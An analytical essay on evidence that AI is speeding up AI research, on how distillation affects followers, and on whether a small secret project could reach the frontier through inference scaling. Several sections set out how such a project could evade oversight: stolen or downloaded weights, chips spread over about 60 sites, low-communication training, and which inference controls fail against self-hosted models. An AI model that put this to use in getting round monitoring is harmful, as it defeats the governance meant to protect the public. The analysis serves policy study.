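Estimates of how much AI speeds up AI development have risen quickly. In April 2026, Anthropic said that to double its overall pace of progress, AI would have to raise productivity about ten times more than it had so far. Redwood Research disputed this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* and guessed that making researchers' labour about five times faster would be enough. In September, Anthropic still reported that AI had not produced a sustained doubling of its pace. Zvi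 Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, released that month, reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, the nonprofit that measures agents' time horizons, spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main result, which is that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, the company made about as much progress in one year as it previously would have in two.

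METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the current acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI assistance. Since the pace rose by 90%, AI assistance alone would have raised it by about 70%, to roughly 1.7 times the old pace. Anthropic's September finding may therefore still be literally true on METR's central estimate, although the range of uncertainty extends well beyond a doubling.

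Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that the index measures tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. In informal Slack polls, staff using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive, but METR treats the polls as very weak evidence.

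Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers a roadmap for going faster. If he is right, rivals can't copy the speed-up for now, but could copy at least part of it once they learned how it worked. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. According to him, METR also found that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

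METR saw no major obstacle to further acceleration over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion. In April, Epoch AI wrote that the gains from running AI on a company's own research were "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", and expected that to change within a few years. Seven months later, METR's central estimate is already close to a doubling.

### Followers and leaders

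Suppose distillation gave a follower a one-time threefold gain in effective compute, while research agents doubled the leader's advantage every year. The leader would cancel the follower's gain in about 1.6 years (log 3 / log 2).

However, followers can gain from distillation repeatedly, because each new release gives them a better model to learn from. Anthropic says that when it released a new Claude model during MiniMax's alleged distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A follower with that kind of access speeds up when the leader does, and the gap between them is mostly a delay.

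The delay has two main parts. One is the time the leader uses a model internally before selling it. The Indian Express reports that one of the unreleased models behind Anthropic's speed-up finished training in July, about four months before METR's report. The other is the follower's own training run, which takes perhaps three months. At the frontier's recent rate of 14 points a year on the capabilities index, a seven-month delay amounts to about 8 points. The same delay would amount to about 11 points if the frontier moved 1.4 times as fast, and about 16 if it moved 1.9 times as fast. If the frontier sped up, a follower could therefore fall further behind in capability even if it copied every release on schedule.

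Followers can shorten the delay by using their own agents, including open-weight ones, but they have fewer chips to run the agents and the experiments the agents propose. For now, the evidence for distillation is stronger on narrow skills, where a few billion tokens can transfer most of a larger model's performance. The evidence for research agents comes mainly from one company and is largely redacted. But if METR's estimate is roughly right, agents are likely to widen frontier companies' lead faster than distillation narrows it. That would change if frontier companies published their methods or if a shortage of compute for experiments limited the gains from agents.

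## Whether a small secret project could reach the frontier this way

A frontier training run costs more than a small hidden group can afford, and a company with enough money for one is hard to hide. This is a good reason to doubt that a secret project could suddenly overtake everyone else. Inference scaling would weaken this reason if a group could start from someone else's model, run it far longer than ordinary users do, and use the results to build a better model.

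The older "brain in a box" scenario assumed an undiscovered method that needs very little compute, whereas inference scaling gets its gains by using more compute. A secret project that relied on inference scaling would need a strong model, enough chips, a way to turn good answers into a better model, and a way to stay hidden.

### A model to start from

A project that rents its model can use the best one on sale, but it leaves records with the seller. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models while they run, reports from company documentation that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon all count the tokens in each request and link requests to a customer's account. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and Google's standard period is 90 days. False accounts can hide a customer for a while, but Anthropic says it traced the ones it accuses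 MiniMax of using.

Running an open-weight model leaves no such records, and anyone with the weights can fine-tune away the developer's safety training. A project that starts from an open-weight model is about four months behind the frontier on average, according to Epoch AI.

Stolen weights from a frontier developer would avoid both problems, though Ord thinks inference scaling makes them less valuable because a thief still has to pay to generate every answer. In his earlier essay for Forethought, he also says that the saving on training shrinks over time anyway, because the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 had been falling about fourfold a year as methods and chips improved. At that rate, weights that save a thief $100 million today would save $25 million next year and about $6 million the year after.

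Running costs matter more as the number of tasks grows. Suppose a model cost $500 million to train, and a task costs $1 with ordinary inference or $100 with a hundred times as much inference. The table shows what share of the total cost a thief avoids.

| Tasks | At $1 a task | At $100 a task |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 99.8% |
| 1 million | 99.8% | 83% |
| 100 million | 83% | 5% |
| 1 billion | 33% | 0.5% |

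A secret AI project would probably need more inference than a thief who wants 10,000 answers and less than one who wants to run a rival service. If one chip could run ten agents (an invented figure), running as many research agents as Anthropic does would cost about $79 million a year, and stealing the model would save 86% of the first year's total cost. If each agent needed a hundred times as much inference, the running costs would rise to $7.9 billion and theft would save only 6%.

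Inference scaling therefore does more to deter weight theft by a commercial rival than by a secret project, which has no customers to serve. Ord's argument also assumes that training compute stays at about GPT-5's level while inference grows a hundredfold. If developers go back to much larger training runs, stealing the weights becomes more attractive again.

### Enough chips for one large search

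OpenAI has published enough about one very large search to estimate what a small group would need to attempt something similar. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced a proof that the standard equations for fluid motion can break down after a finite time. Mathematicians had worked on the question for roughly 90 years, and it is one of seven problems with a $1 million prize. According to Business Today's *OpenAI says it cracked 90 year old, Navier Stokes maths problem*, about 10,000 agents worked in groups, some looking for a proof and others for a counterexample, and shared useful findings. They reached the result in 88 hours, after 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens.

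At October 2026 list prices, 130 billion output tokens cost $6.5 million from GPT-6 Astra and about $113,000 from the open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro. At ten agents per chip, the search would fit on 1,000 chips, which rent for about $264,000 over 88 hours. These figures leave out the tokens the agents read. They also leave out the other problems OpenAI tried at the same time, which brought the total to roughly 300 billion output tokens, according to NDTV Profit's *What's Navier-Stokes?*

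A well-funded small group could pay for one such search, but it could not have bought the model, because OpenAI used an internal one that it called "significantly more capable" than Astra. No public evidence shows that an open-weight model could find the proof with the same number of tokens, or even with a thousand times as many.

The group also couldn't run many searches at once. A thousand chips are about 0.06% of OpenAI's fleet, so OpenAI could run more than 1,700 searches of this size in parallel if it used every chip.

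### From good answers to a better model

A group with a strong model and 1,000 chips has a useful research tool, but to overtake anyone it has to use that tool to build a better model. The route Ord takes most seriously is iterated distillation and amplification, the cycle behind AlphaGo Zero. He describes AlphaGo Zero as a proof of concept for "a small team at a leading lab". That precedent helps a hidden group less than it seems to, because the small team had a leading lab's hardware.

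Training on 1,000 chips is slow. At their peak rate, 1,000 Nvidia H100s perform 10¹⁸ floating-point operations (FLOP) a second, so a run the size of GPT-4's would take nearly eight months. The 10²⁶ FLOP that xAI reportedly used on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 would take more than three years. Real training runs reach only part of the peak rate, so both would take longer.

The group could skip pre-training by starting from open or stolen weights. If Ord is right that training a model to reason at length takes little compute, 1,000 chips are enough for some valuable post-training. The group could make a model unusually good at one narrow skill whose results can be checked, such as finding software flaws. However, frontier developers do the same work with hundreds of times as many chips, and the small group learns of their improvements only after release.

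To suddenly overtake the frontier developers, a small project would need a cycle of improvement that gains far more from each unit of compute than anything they are running. Nobody has publicly shown such a cycle for language models. If one exists, a large developer that finds it can run it faster. The small project's best chance is to find it first and keep it secret long enough to pull ahead, which would depend more on an original idea than on inference.

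### Staying hidden

A frontier training run works best with its chips in one place, where governments can look for an enormous building and power supply. Ord expects inference scaling to make this monitoring less useful because developers can spread inference over many sites. A developer that doesn't need one huge site would also have less reason to cooperate with governments in return for faster approval of a power plant.

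Such sites might have to communicate very little. In the Navier–Stokes search, the agents sent about nine messages a second in total, which an ordinary internet connection can carry. A group with 1,000 chips could put sixteen in each of about 60 locations, enough at each to hold a model of DeepSeek's size. Ansari describes networks that even split a single request among machines in different countries. The low-communication training methods he cites could also make each site look like ordinary computing.

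Spreading chips across sites helps a small project less than it helps a government or large company that wants to hide 100,000 of them. On Epoch AI's estimates, 1,000 chips are about one in 20,000 of the world's total, so monitoring of the largest data centres would miss a project of that size even if it kept every chip in one room.

Ord also expects customer checks and chip export controls to become less effective, because more companies can supply inference than can host a frontier training run. The argument about customer checks is convincing. A cloud company that screens training customers deals with a few large buyers and long jobs. Screening inference would mean examining huge numbers of small automated requests, and Ansari compares that to communications surveillance, which raises much harder privacy questions than financial reporting does. The argument about export controls is weaker.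 Every extra token takes chip time wherever the chip is, so a country that can't import enough chips still has too few, even if it spreads them out.

Ansari lists twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference, from counting tokens to suspending a customer, and finds that companies already sell the basic technology for fifteen of them. He then rates each method against adversaries with different resources and roles. The table shows how many he considers adequate.

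| Adversary | Low resources | Medium resources | State-level resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| User who sends requests to someone else's service | 13 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Deployer who runs the model for itself or others | 9 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Most of the twenty measures work through the company that runs the model, so they fail when the adversary runs it. Ansari rates seventeen inadequate and three partly effective against a state-level deployer. Rate limits are one of the three, and they partly work because a deployer has to go through a commercial platform to reach many customers. That reason doesn't apply to a secret project, which doesn't want customers.

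The ratings are judgements, and a second person who checked seven of the twenty agreed exactly on five. The ratings also assume that a major commercial provider serves the model. Ansari treats an open-weight model on private machines as a gap in coverage, because no shared system could monitor it, and leaves such cases to controls on the chips. The nine measures rated adequate against a poorly resourced deployer therefore offer little protection against a small group that runs downloaded weights on its own servers.

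### Training-compute thresholds

MIRI's proposed agreement to halt the development of superintelligence would set much lower limits on training compute than the thresholds in existing laws. The table shows how long 1,000 H100s would take to reach each threshold at their peak rate.

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's proposal: declaration, approval and oversight | 10²² | 3 hours |
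| MIRI's proposal: ban on larger post-training runs | 10²³ | 28 hours |
| MIRI's proposal: ban on larger training runs | 10²⁴ | 12 days |
| EU AI Act: presumption of systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 4 months |
| California's SB 53, and a US executive order since revoked | 10²⁶ | 3 years |

The laws in force were written for large companies. A 1,000-chip project could train for months without reaching the EU's compute threshold, and it would need far less compute if it started from downloaded weights. MIRI's limits would cover such a project, but inspectors could enforce them only if they could detect training runs that last a few hours or days.

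Ansari reviewed EU, US and UK rules and found no threshold that counts inference after release. Ord notes that the EU's Code of Practice, which sets out the AI Act's duties for the most advanced models, does require developers to account for inference compute. This requirement covers only models already under the rules, and heavy inference doesn't automatically bring a model under them. However, the EU's AI Office can designate a model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities.

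Ord considers adding a second threshold, perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP, to cover smaller models whose post-training lets them gain a lot from heavy use of inference. This would make the rules more complicated and the boundary less clear. Counting inference directly would be harder still, because present thresholds apply to a model and the new one would depend on how somebody used it. Ord also suggests testing what a model can do with a large inference budget.

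Ruiloba Portilla concludes that inference scaling weakens training thresholds without making them useless. Scores eventually plateau at any given level of training compute, so a limit on training also limits what inference can add. One of his comparisons is between models on either side of MIRI's proposed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. On a test of reasoning over long documents, models trained with 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP needed about ten times as many tokens as models trained with 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP to reach the same score.

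OpenAI's two open-weight models also fall on either side of the 10²⁴ FLOP limit. Ruiloba Portilla uses estimates of 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP for gpt-oss-20b and 4.9 × 10²⁴ for gpt-oss-120b. Judging by their benchmark scores, a developer that obeyed the limit and compensated with more inference would have nearly matched gpt-oss-120b in competition mathematics but fallen well short of it in medical conversations.

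This evidence does not cover repeated attempts with a verifier, which is how a secret project would probably search for software flaws. Ruiloba Portilla also had too little data to tell whether the exchange rate between training and inference is changing. A fixed limit also becomes less effective as the training compute needed for a given capability falls. Ansari estimates that this requirement falls about threefold a year, so in a little over two years a developer could do with 10²⁴ FLOP what takes 10²⁵ now.

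### The secret project inside a large developer

Large developers have advantages that a small secret project would lack, since they train the strongest models, own or rent the chips, and can use a model for months before anyone outside sees it.

OpenAI's mathematical results show how large an advantage an unreleased model can give its developer. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results from an internal version of Astra. The tokens needed to find them would have cost roughly $2,000 at the price of GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model. Almost anyone could have paid for that much inference, but nobody outside OpenAI had access to the internal version of Astra. The ten results are a selection, so an outsider might have to spend more once failed problems are included.

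By September, OpenAI was using an even stronger model, which it had been training since 28 August. It started the Navier–Stokes search on 1 September and had the proof four days later. On 6 October it released 722 manuscripts from the same model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took about as much compute as three hours of reasoning in ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive consumer tier. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and that a single agent with a single prompt produced nearly all the results. The manuscripts cover 372 groups of results, or about one for every eleven problems. If failed attempts took as much compute as successful ones, each group required about 32 hours of Pro reasoning, including the failures.

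The manuscripts need careful checking. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that OpenAI withdrew three of them a day after publication because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. About 42% of the main results have a version that a computer can check. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the rest to be correct or fixable but thinks some may contain serious errors. Mathematics is also a favourable case for inference because a program can often verify the answer, so a large lead there doesn't prove an equal lead in other work.

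Infobae reported on 29 November that the model was still not public, twelve weeks after the Navier–Stokes proof. OpenAI says it is working to release the model responsibly. Delay can be a sensible precaution with a dangerous model, but a small project renting the best available model would have had a weaker one for those twelve weeks.

Ord expects inference during training to make such gaps harder to see, because he reads the EU's AI Act as imposing duties only once a company puts a model on the market. Ansari cites Matteo Pistillo, who reads the Act as covering AI systems a company uses internally, with narrow exceptions. Even if Pistillo is right, nobody has worked out how to apply the duties to internal inference. Policymakers might then be unable to tell whether progress was speeding up or whether they needed emergency measures. The public couldn't try the strongest models, so opinion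 would adjust late and the eventual release would be a greater shock.

OpenAI's model was not secret in this full sense, because the company announced what it had done, but OpenAI chose what to show. An advisory panel of mathematicians had urged AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and compute behind their results, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI published compute estimates and ten summaries of the model's reasoning. Sutherland also wants to see the thousands of problems the model failed to solve.

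Later results were harder to examine. On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. A committee of five physicists convened by OpenAI accepted it on 10 November. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the committee published about a million lines of computer-checkable proof, but that nobody had yet released the 1,147-page written version.

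Ord recommends requiring companies to disclose what their current systems can do and how they plan to improve them. He also sees a case for regulating the company as a whole, so that its duties don't depend on releasing a particular model. Such rules would cover the few organisations able to keep a frontier model to themselves, but would miss a small group with downloaded weights. That group could do serious harm by exploiting one software flaw, but it would be unlikely to overtake the frontier while its starting model was months old and it had a tiny fraction of the leaders' chips.
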